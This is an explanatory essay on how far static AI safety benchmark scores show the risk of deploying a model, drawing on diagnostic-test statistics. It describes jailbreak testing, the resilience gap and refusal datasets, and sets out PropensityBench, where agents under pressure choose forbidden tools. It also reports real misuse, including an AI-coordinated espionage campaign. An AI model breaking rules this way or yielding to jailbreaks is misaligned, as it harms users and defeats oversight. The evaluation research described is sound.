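# When static benchmark scores are valid evidence about the risk of deploying an AI model

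## Safety benchmarks and the medical test analogy

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that testers give to every AI model in the same form and score by the same rule. The score is usually the percentage of items the model answered correctly, refused, or handled safely. Computer scientists have long used benchmarks to compare the performance of systems. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now also use them to judge safety. They publish the scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to treat the scores as evidence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

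A release decision depends on deployment risk, meaning how likely and how severe the harm is from releasing a given model, in a given setting, to given users. A benchmark score records only what the model did on the test items, so inferring deployment risk from it requires further argument. Doctors face much the same problem when they infer an illness from a blood test, and medical statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when that inference is sound. Most of their methods also apply to AI models, though the analogy is imperfect in a couple of places.

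### What safety benchmarks measure

Some safety benchmarks measure dangerous capability: whether the model knows or can do something that would help a person cause serious harm. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes over a definition from philosophy, on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Many capability items look like ordinary exam questions. Here is a harmless one in that format:

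> Which machine would a laboratory use to separate cells from the liquid they float in? (A) incubator (B) centrifuge (C) freezer (D) microscope

The scoring rule gives a point for B. Real items cover knowledge that sits closer to weapons or to breaking into computers.

Refusal benchmarks contain requests that a model ought to turn down, for instance:

> Write ten five-star reviews of my restaurant, each in the voice of a different customer who ate there last week.

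A judge (a person, a program or another language model) labels each response, and here the model earns its point by declining.

Then there is the model's own tendency to misbehave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, call this propensity, meaning what a model would do as opposed to what it can do. Their items put the model to work as an agent, which means that it can call software tools. Each item sets a task and supplies two tools that would both finish it, one allowed and one forbidden. A mild item on the same pattern:

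> Summarise last month's printer faults. You may request the fault log from the office manager. You also have a tool that opens the log with the manager's password; company policy forbids its use.

In PropensityBench, the allowed tool keeps returning errors, so the model has to choose between failing at the task and breaking the rule. The items also add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and the score reflects how often the model breaks the rule.

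A good result on one of these kinds of benchmark can't substitute for a good result on another. Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability was largely decoupled from propensity. A highly capable model may rarely use its capabilities to cause harm, while a less capable one may still misuse the tools it has.

### The analogy

The medical terms below come from *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for researchers who report how accurate a diagnostic test is.

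| Medicine | AI safety benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Patient | The model |
| Test | The benchmark |
| Target condition: what the test is meant to detect | The model would cause harm above a stated level in a stated deployment |
| Reference standard: the best available way to find out whether the condition is present | The best available way to find out whether the model would cause that harm |
| Positive result: points to the condition | A high capability score, a low refusal score, a high rate of misbehaviour |
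| Negative result: points away from it | A low capability score, a high refusal score, a low rate of misbehaviour |

Readers can easily misinterpret these results because a high capability score suggests more risk, while a high refusal score suggests less. A developer may report both as large percentages in the same document.

The target condition needs the most care. Something like "a person with ordinary biology training, using the public chat version with its usual safeguards, could complete a step towards a weapon that they could not complete without it" is much closer to a usable condition than "the model is dangerous", which nobody could check. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the worry that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon covers more than one outcome. The model might provide technically sound protocols,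 or it might meaningfully help someone plan an attack, and testers would measure these differently. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, adds that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm.

The analogy also first weakens here, because a patient's illness stays the same from place to place, whereas a model's target condition depends on where the model is deployed. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, treats risk as depending on the terms of access and the surrounding platform as well as on the model. A model behind a monitored interface should therefore count as a different patient from the same model offered as a free download. The harm also lies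 in the future, so a safety benchmark is more like a test that predicts a heart attack than one that detects a heart attack in progress. Bossuyt and colleagues count tests of future health as medical tests, so this second difference is fairly minor.

Most benchmarks return a number, which becomes a positive or negative result only when someone chooses a cut-off. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a blood measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men whose diagnoses were established by biopsy. With a cut-off of 0.08, the measure caught 98% of the significant cancers but cleared only 16% of the men who had none. Raising the cut-off to 0.15 meant it caught only 72% of the cancers but cleared 57% of the men without them. A developer who decides that 60% on a biology benchmark counts as "high" is making the same trade-off between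 catching dangerous models and clearing safe ones.

### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose a benchmark flags 90% of the models that are dangerous (in the sense of some well-specified target condition) and clears 80% of those that are not. The figures are hypothetical, since confirmed dangerous models are too scarce for anyone to estimate real ones. Now run the benchmark on 1,000 models, of which 5% are dangerous:

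| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (flagged) | 45 true positives | 190 false positives | 235 |
| Negative (cleared) | 5 false negatives | 760 true negatives | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, 45 of 50, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears, 760 of 950, or 0.80. Both measures divide by column totals in the table, while predictive values divide by row totals. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, 45 of 235, or 19%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared models that are harmless, 760 of 765, or 99.3%.

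High sensitivity is easy to achieve if specificity is ignored, because a test can flag everything. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) documents this problem in R-Judge, a benchmark on which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's headline metric ignores true negatives, and a rule that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on it. Five of the 21 models compared scored lower, even though they could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

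Someone deciding whether to release a model has the test result and wants to infer the model's true condition, so they need a predictive value. Sensitivity and specificity instead give the probability of a result given the true condition. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that they do not inform clinical decisions at all, and suggests that researchers report them partly because they are easier to measure. The first claim seems a little strong, since sensitivity and specificity are two of the three inputs to a predictive value. But the third input, how common the condition is, changes the predictive value a great deal.

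If half of the 1,000 models are dangerous, the same benchmark, with its error rates unchanged, flags 450 of the 500 dangerous models and 100 of the 500 harmless ones. It clears the other 50 dangerous models and 400 harmless ones. A positive result is now right 82% of the time, up from 19%. A negative result is right 89% of the time, down from 99.3%, so the dangerous share of the models that pass rises from 0.7% to 11%, about seventeen times as high. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* (Graziadio, Winter and colleagues, 2020) works through the same numbers for a medical test.

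Likelihood ratios separate what the test contributes from where one started. The ratio for a given result is the probability of that result in a dangerous model divided by its probability in a harmless one:

- positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5
- negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125

Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) explain in *Likelihood ratios*, written for eye doctors, that the odds before a test multiplied by the likelihood ratio give the odds after it. If 5% of models are dangerous, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 0.125 lowers the odds that a given model is dangerous from 1:19 to 1:152. If half are dangerous, the same pass lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:8. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives the usual rough guide to these ratios, which treats 4.5 as a small increase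 in the likelihood of disease and 0.125 as a moderate decrease. So even a benchmark with respectable accuracy would do little by itself to establish whether a model is dangerous.

When evaluators assess a single model, they have no population to count, so they use a pre-test probability instead. This is a judgement of how likely the model is to be unsafe, made before anyone looks at the score, and it might draw on how the model's predecessor behaved and on the results of other tests. No benchmark provides this number, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Parikh and colleagues recommend running the calculation with several sensible values. When a model passes a safety test, the most important value to include is the highest one that an informed person would defend.

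The starting probability that a model is dangerous has gone up. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that laboratories implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The reasoning is that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help build a bioweapon. This was a decent argument while models were weak, partly because the danger was improbable before anyone ran the quiz. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). ASL-3 is Anthropic's set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons of mass destruction. Models have become much more capable since then.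 If a benchmark's accuracy stays the same while the starting probability rises, the same low score leaves a higher probability of danger with each generation.

When dangerous models are rare, a developer that has cleared a dozen models without disaster has learned little about whether its benchmarks would catch a dangerous one. If 5% of models are dangerous, a benchmark that flagged models at random would still be right about 95% of the ones it cleared. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* raises this problem with the medical rule of thumb that a negative result on a sensitive test rules out the disease. At low prevalence, even an insensitive test can have a high negative predictive value.

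This all assumes that sensitivity and specificity are constant, which is a simplification. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes, while Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that they are not fixed properties of a test. Parikh and colleagues give one reason to favor the second view, noting that sensitivity drops in early disease, when sick people are hard to tell from healthy ones. The AI equivalent would be a model just over the threshold for being dangerous, which is also the kind of model whose release people are most likely to dispute.

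### Matching the claim to the evidence

A score's likelihood ratio depends on the question the score is used to answer, and people use the same score to answer several. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) proposes checking what an experiment measured and what claims that measurement supports. In her example, naming the capital of Laos from memory and picking it out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane both tell you something about a person's knowledge of geography, but they are different kinds of evidence. Similarly, a model's ability to spot errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

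Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turn this into a method. Validity, on their account, belongs to a claim together with its evidence, and a benchmark has none on its own. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". They borrow their types of validity from psychological testing, and these four matter most here:

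- Content validity: the items cover the relevant cases.
- Construct validity: the items measure the abstract quality that the claim names, such as "reasoning", and not a neighbour of it, such as memory.
- Criterion validity: the score predicts some outcome, or agrees with a standard that people already trust.
- External validity: the result carries over to other settings.

How much evidence a claim needs for each type of validity depends on how broad the claim is. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a model answers such questions accurately needs mainly content and external validity. The claim that it has general reasoning ability needs every type, and Salaudeen and colleagues find the evidence for construct validity unclear. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on the same work, Reuel (2025) notes that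 people might use one GPQA score to decide whether a model can reason at graduate level, write a research paper or help with high-school homework.

Claims about deployment risk mostly concern an outcome that the benchmark did not measure, so criterion validity matters most. One way to establish it is to check the benchmark's sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard.

A model might score about 97% on a safety benchmark by refusing 504 of 520 harmful requests and answering the other 16.

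A rule-in claim says that the result shows a danger is present. The 16 answers are initial evidence for such a claim. A tester would still have to reproduce them, check that the content is accurate, and show that it would let someone do harm they couldn't otherwise do. The other 504 items hardly matter for this claim, and neither does whether the 520 requests resemble real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a reproduced harmful output can be very strong evidence that a model can produce it, stronger than any number of clean results could be as evidence that it can't. This is still a narrower claim than one of harm above a stated level.

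A rule-out claim, that the result shows a danger to be absent, is much harder to support with the same score. It needs evidence that the benchmark would have flagged the model if the model were dangerous, which is hard to get when the harm is rare. Kaur calculates how strong the evidence from a perfect score of 520 out of 520 would be. For a model that produces harm on 1% of prompts compared with one that does so on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For 0.1% compared with 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Kaur assumes that the items are roughly independent, each with the stated chance of producing harm.

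With capability benchmarks, a rule-out claim also needs some assurance that a low score reflects inability rather than a poor attempt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* describes this as the distinction between competence and performance. Developers still make rule-out claims. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic drew on human-run evaluations as well as automated ones, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence.

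A rate claim concerns how often a behaviour will occur in live use, for example that the model will answer 3% of the harmful requests it receives. The mix of test items matters a great deal for such a claim, because a result of 16 in 520 describes the model's behaviour only on a list that somebody wrote. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They object to calling these proportions probabilities of unsafe behaviour and prefer terms such as "observed frequency". Wording can also change the frequency a lot. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o4-mini had a propensity score of 15.8% when the forbidden tools had harmful-sounding names and 59.3% when the names sounded innocent, although the tools did the same thing and carried the same warnings in both versions. It's hard to say which figure is closer to the rate in live use,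 or whether either is close.

Finally, a comparison claim is that one model is safer than another. Suppose a rival refused 489 of the same 520 requests. If the testers used the same settings and judge for both models, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the first model refuses more of these requests. This conclusion doesn't require knowing how dangerous either model is. It is harder to conclude that the first model is safer, because another benchmark may rank the two differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compares three benchmarks of agent safety and finds that they rank the same 18 models differently. The three benchmarks measure different behaviours, so their rankings can differ without any of them being wrong.

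*AILuminate* (2025), the safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons, condenses its results into a single top-level grade to help non-technical users with questions like "Should I release this system?". It sets its grades relative to the best accessible systems of the day. A good grade is therefore evidence that a model compares well with its contemporaries, but it does not establish that any of them are safe enough for a given deployment.

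## Which cases a benchmark contains, and how they differ from real misuse

Researchers estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity from a trial on particular cases, and the estimates can change when the cases do. For a safety benchmark, the "cases" could be either the models used to try it out or the items it contains. Both can differ from what a developer encounters after release. These two problems have different causes and need different remedies, though people often confuse them.

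### Spectrum bias in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported spectrum bias in 1978, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. They observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, depending for instance on how severe the disease was. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) recount in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* that promising new tests kept failing in medical practice because their developers had validated them on a different mix of people.

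A trial of a diagnostic test can easily end up with the wrong mix of cases if it compares people who clearly have a disease with people who clearly don't. Such a trial is simple to run because the diagnoses are beyond dispute, but it leaves out the borderline patients, for whom a doctor most needs a test.

Einhauser and colleagues measured how much excluding borderline samples changes the apparent accuracy of COVID-19 antibody tests. They used blood samples from 856 people, drawn from a random sample of residents in one part of Germany. Their reference standard was a laboratory assay of whether each sample could neutralise a stand-in for the virus. They calculated the accuracy of several antibody tests on the whole group, then again without the 241 samples that had intermediate neutralisation values. Every test appeared more accurate without the borderline samples. Sensitivity, the share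 of positives a test detects, rose by about 2 percentage points for one Roche test and by about 7 for another, to 100%. For a test from the manufacturer YHLO, it rose by nearly 10 points from 85.3%. The higher figures closely resembled those the manufacturers had published. Einhauser and colleagues fixed their exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis once, so they did not search for a rule that would produce a dramatic result.

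Researchers compare studies of diagnostic tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Across 218 evaluations, those that compared patients with a separate control group gave ratios about three times as high as those that used an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), which covered 487 studies, estimated that a more extreme design, comparing severe cases with healthy controls, inflated the ratio 4.9 times. The interval for that estimate ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the threefold figure is safer to rely on.

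The earlier hypothetical benchmark, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, has a diagnostic odds ratio of (0.90 / 0.10) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 36. If the trial's design had tripled that ratio, the true ratio would be 12. With specificity still at 80%, sensitivity would then be 75%, and the benchmark would miss a quarter of the dangerous models instead of a tenth.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group and becomes an error when applied to a different one. A change of group doesn't always make a test look worse on every measure. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), moving a test from a high-risk population to a low-risk one usually lowers its sensitivity and raises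 its specificity.

### Spectrum bias and unrepresentative items

In the analogy with medicine, the model is the patient, so spectrum bias in the strict sense concerns which models are used to check the benchmark. Suppose a developer tests a refusal benchmark on ten models with no safety training and ten with extensive safety training. The first group refuses about 5% of the harmful requests and the second about 97%. A cut-off at 80% separates the two groups with 100% sensitivity and specificity.

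The models up for release have all had safety training. Some would cause slightly more harm than the developer will accept, and others slightly less. If they all score between 95% and 99%, they all pass, and the benchmark's sensitivity in this group is zero. A stricter cut-off would help only if the riskier models also had lower scores. The original trial can't show whether they do, because it included no models like these.

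Capability benchmarks can have a similar weakness. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) ran ten models on several sets of biology questions and derived an overall measure of each model's ability. Scores on the biology part of WMDP had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with that measure, where 0 would mean no relationship. Scores on a new set of questions they had built correlated at 0.94. The comparison favors the new set, because they had kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, and ten models is a small sample. WMDP presumably still distinguishes a model that knows no biology from one that knows a lot, but a correlation of 0.11 gives little reason to trust it for finer distinctions.

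Unrepresentative items are a separate problem, and they can mislead a developer who has only one model to assess. Suppose that model A refuses 98% of blatant requests for harmful help but only 40% of disguised ones. On a benchmark in which 90% of the items are blatant, it refuses 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 40% = 92%. If 80% of the harmful requests it receives after release are disguised, it refuses 0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 40% = 52%. Even if the benchmark items and the judge's labels had no errors, the share of harmful requests that get through would be six times the share implied by the benchmark score. Adding more items in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 92% more precise.

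Adding a second hypothetical model shows that comparisons can go wrong as well:

| | Blatant requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Benchmark score (90% blatant) | Refusal in live misuse (20% blatant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 40% | 92% | 52% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 88% | 74% |

Although model A looks safer on the benchmark, model B refuses far more of the real misuse. With these refusal rates, A refuses more requests overall only where blatant requests make up more than about 79% of the total. An evaluator who knew the mix of requests in deployment could correct the scores by weighting the refusal rates, but could not tell from a single overall percentage that there were two rates to weight.

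A benchmark of blatantly harmful requests overstates how well a model detects harmful requests. Whether the benchmark can detect bad models is a separate question, and a developer could fix the mix of items completely without answering it. People confuse the two problems because a model's refusal behaviour is itself a kind of diagnostic test, in which requests correspond to patients and harmful intent to disease. Measuring the refusal rate on blatant requests is like measuring a medical test's sensitivity on severe cases, which inflates the result.

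### What the items contain

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks, for instance with a fixed list of prompts already known to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 test for new forms of a familiar risk, often by generating prompts automatically. Five cover problems that machine learning researchers have documented well but safety testers rarely look for, such as the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training data. Only two are designed to find dangers that nobody had foreseen.

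Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a fixed list can contain only what somebody thought to include. A count of benchmarks also doesn't measure how much each one influences release decisions. A more avoidable problem is that the designers of only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out, so anyone reading a score from the other 138 has to work out the gaps alone.

Language is one gap between benchmarks and real misuse. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that 165 are in English only. It also classed the code repositories of 137 as stale, which suggests that many designers do not revise their items as misuse changes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found that agent benchmarks disproportionately test threats from outside, such as malicious instructions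 hidden in a web page, and neglect risks that arise within the agent itself.

The most detailed evidence about individual items concerns AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that later benchmarks have drawn on heavily. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the requests in each collection that closely resembled another in the same collection. Of AdvBench's 520 requests, over 45% were near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. Because there is no agreed threshold for calling two requests duplicates, Golchin and Wetter compared AdvBench with an equally large subset of a collection of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had a much smaller share of duplicates,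 at 16%, though this was still higher than the 3.5% in its own comparison set.

A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near-duplicate too, so the second refusal adds almost no evidence. Kaur's likelihood ratio of about 0.07 for a perfect score of 520 out of 520 depends on the items being roughly independent. If the 520 items amounted to only 260 independent requests, the same calculation would give about 0.27, and a perfect score would be fairly modest rather than strong evidence for the lower of Kaur's two failure rates.

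Golchin and Wetter also counted the most frequent words and phrases in the two collections. Many were openly alarming, and phrases like "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught" came up again and again. A harmless item in this style might be:

> Give me step-by-step instructions for deceiving diners with fake restaurant reviews without getting caught.

Few people who wanted fake reviews would word their request that way. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers conceal their purpose, and that such wording mostly tests whether a model reacts to alarming words. In their experiments on ten models, refusals fell sharply without the alarming wording. Both work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company, so they have some commercial interest in concluding that existing datasets are poor. However, anyone can easily check the duplicates. They base their account of how attackers behave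 on older security research, and it needs support from records of actual misuse.

WMDP has nearly the opposite defect, because models rarely refuse its questions. Brown and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, which had strong safety training for their time, answered over 99.9% of them. This was reasonable, since the questions are mostly only adjacent to misuse and answering them breaks no provider's rules. WMDP can still test knowledge, which requires the model to answer, but its scores contain almost no information about safeguards. A developer who reported AdvBench and WMDP together would have tested requests that almost any trained model refuses and questions that almost any model will answer, but very little in between.

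Brown and colleagues tried to write items in that area. They had a model rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, then kept those that capable models agreed on, that models with safety training refused and that weak models answered wrongly. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates met all three criteria, including 50 biology questions. Such a low yield may help explain why designers so often settle for easier material.

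Misuse may not be visible in any single request. In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had earlier asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. No sensible benchmark would require a model to refuse that question. When harm depends on a combination of innocent-looking requests, a refusal rate is the wrong measurement, however well chosen the items are. Brown and colleagues argue for safeguards that follow a user's requests over time. Testing those safeguards requires items that each contain a whole history of requests.

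### What detected misuse looks like

Developers' threat reports give some idea of how people misuse models, and much of it is office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely based in Cambodia, that posed as law firms offering to recover money for fraud victims. The group most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets. Another group ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. It used the model to write advertisements, analyse its accounts and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. These tasks are quite different from a benchmark of alarming requests written only in English.

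Real misuse does include some blatant requests. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement tried to get ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had it edit status reports on such operations, and those reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model. A typical benchmark would have given credit for the refusal but probably wouldn't have included anything like the editing request. The refusal was still worthwhile, even though it evidently didn't prevent the campaign.

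Misuse for cyberattacks also differs because AI agents carry out much of it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Guru and colleagues matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the median account had used the model for 16 of them.

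The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly (0.27) with the risk score that Guru and colleagues assigned it. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. Unlike them, the group had software that let its AI agent link the stages of an attack and choose its own next steps. An evaluator who wrote one benchmark item per technique would miss this difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, suggests that this way of working has spread. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the steps, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

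These reports show only the misuse that somebody caught and chose to write up. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours heavy users. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. OpenAI relies largely on what the scammers typed, and could not verify how much money the scammers made.

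The selection of cases in threat reports could distort the picture in either direction. The reports miss the most careful attackers, because nobody noticed them, and also people who made one crude request, were refused and gave up. They therefore can't support a figure like "80% of misuse is disguised". Records of ordinary traffic would be a better source for that, and OpenAI has compared some of its test results with live use. Threat reports do show that lists of single, blatant requests leave out whole kinds of misuse. This undermines a rule-out claim based on such a list, but it doesn't provide a number to replace the claim.

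### Tests that are unrepresentative on purpose

Benchmark designers can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that they never set out to sample typical requests. An engineer might similarly load a bridge with twice its expected traffic to test its strength. Harmful requests are a small fraction of what people send to a chatbot, and the most dangerous ones are rarer still, so a representative sample of a few hundred requests might contain none. Designers who want to know how a model handles rare and serious cases have to collect them deliberately.

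This reply is a good defence of rule-in claims, which do not depend on whether the items resemble real requests. It also defends a limited comparison claim, that one model withstands a given set of attacks better than another. It does not support a rate claim, because the designers deliberately chose a mix of items that differs from the mix of requests in real use.

For rule-out claims, it matters whether the benchmark's items are harder or easier than real misuse. If they are harder than anything the model will meet, a good score supports the inference that it will handle easier cases too. A good score on easier items doesn't support the same inference about harder cases. AdvBench seems to fall into the easier group, since its alarming wording makes requests easier to recognise and refuse. Anyone who defends it as a stress test would have to show that its requests are harder for models to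 handle safely than real misuse, and the experiments of Golchin and Wetter suggest otherwise.

How hard an item is also depends on the model, so it is something to measure. MLCommons does this in a benchmark that it published in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave each model the same harmful requests in a plain form and in an adversarial form. The adversarial versions used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A single assessment standard applied to the responses in both conditions. The main result is what MLCommons calls the resilience gap:

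resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses to adversarial prompts

Both conditions use the same underlying requests, so the gap between them reflects the effect of the jailbreak, not the topic. Across eight models with downloadable weights, the share of unsafe responses was 7.57 percentage points higher with the jailbreak, rising from 11.08% to 18.65%. Requests about violent crime and indiscriminate weapons showed the largest increases.

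Neither percentage is an estimate of how often these models fail in use. For the plain prompts, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts from the public practice set of AILuminate on 12 models. They kept only prompts to which at least two models (17%) had responded unsafely, and among those they preferred the ones that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, 264 in all, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to adapt. This is a sensible way to find requests on which a jailbreak could make a visible difference, but it also partly determines the baseline failure rate. For the adversarial prompts, the designers chose the versions of each attack that had worked best on three models during development. By an oversight, one of those three was also among the eight they tested, which may have exaggerated that model's gap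 between the plain and adversarial conditions.

The gap alone can be misleading. A model that responds unsafely to half of all plain requests has less room to get worse, so it could show a smaller gap than a model that is safer in both conditions. Maple and colleagues therefore treat baseline safety and resistance to attack as separate properties, and recommend considering both alongside the model's capability, because a model that does nothing is trivially safe. Reporting the two conditions separately at least avoids the problem in the example of models A and B, where one average concealed two very different refusal rates.

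Three of the larger models had a negative gap: they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models might be robust, but they might also have failed to understand the altered prompts or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The automated judge might also have made errors. Whichever explanation is right, the jailbreaks were not harder for these models than the plain requests, so a good score on the jailbreaks would not be evidence that the models can handle plain requests.

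The pattern across models also suggests spectrum bias in its strict sense. The three smaller models (31 billion parameters or fewer) had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger ones must be close to zero. With so few models this is tentative, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark seems to separate small models with fragile safeguards from larger ones, but it is much less clear what it shows about differences among the larger ones. MLCommons left the leading proprietary models out of the trial, partly to keep control of its prompts and partly because the providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing.

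The benchmark also covers only single text prompts, not multi-turn conversations or agents that use tools. Pairing plain and adversarial prompts covers disguised requests, at least for known kinds of attack, but it would not detect the scammers' translation work or the linked stages of the espionage campaign. Eighty percent of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused a coding agent, which this version of the benchmark does not test.

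## Who or what decides the correct answer

In medicine, the reference standard is usually slower, riskier or more expensive than the test under study; otherwise doctors would use it on everyone. Errors in the reference standard distort the test's apparent accuracy, and readers can't detect this from the accuracy figures.

Safety benchmarks need one reference standard for the judge's labels and another for the overall score. Researchers can check the judge's labels for single responses against careful human labels, much as a diagnostic test is checked on individual patients. The overall score has to be checked against whether the model causes harm once people use it. Checking a judge is much easier, so there is far more evidence about judges than about overall scores.

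### How a poor standard distorts accuracy

Suppose a hospital checks a new blood test against an older one that misses a tenth of infections. If the new test detects the infections the older one misses, researchers will record them as false alarms. If it misses them too, it will look more sensitive than it is. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect standard strongly biased the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test tended to share the standard's mistakes and the other did not. This could easily happen with safety judges, for instance if one of the two judges being compared learned from the labels that researchers later use as the standard.

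Automated judges are usually checked against human labels, but people disagree about harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an automated judge labelled the same 1,050 exchanges. One person marked 161 as harmful, the other 103, and the judge 163. Depending on which person is correct, the judge's total is either almost exactly right or nearly 60% too high. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators disagreed with the original labels of a widely used safety dataset on 27.5% of prompts. They changed labels from safe to harmful more often for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for ordinary ones (7.0%), probably because adversarial prompts disguise their purpose.

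Agreement can be much higher than this. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators working from a written rubric gave the same safety label to 182 of 183 responses. A clear rubric presumably helped, though the responses may also have been easier to classify.

Verification bias arises when researchers apply the reference standard to only some of the results, usually the positive ones. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes tests of whether police officers can recognise drug use. In two of them, only people the officers judged to be under the influence received a toxicology test, so drug users the officers missed were never counted. Leaving out unverified people makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic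 studies* explains.

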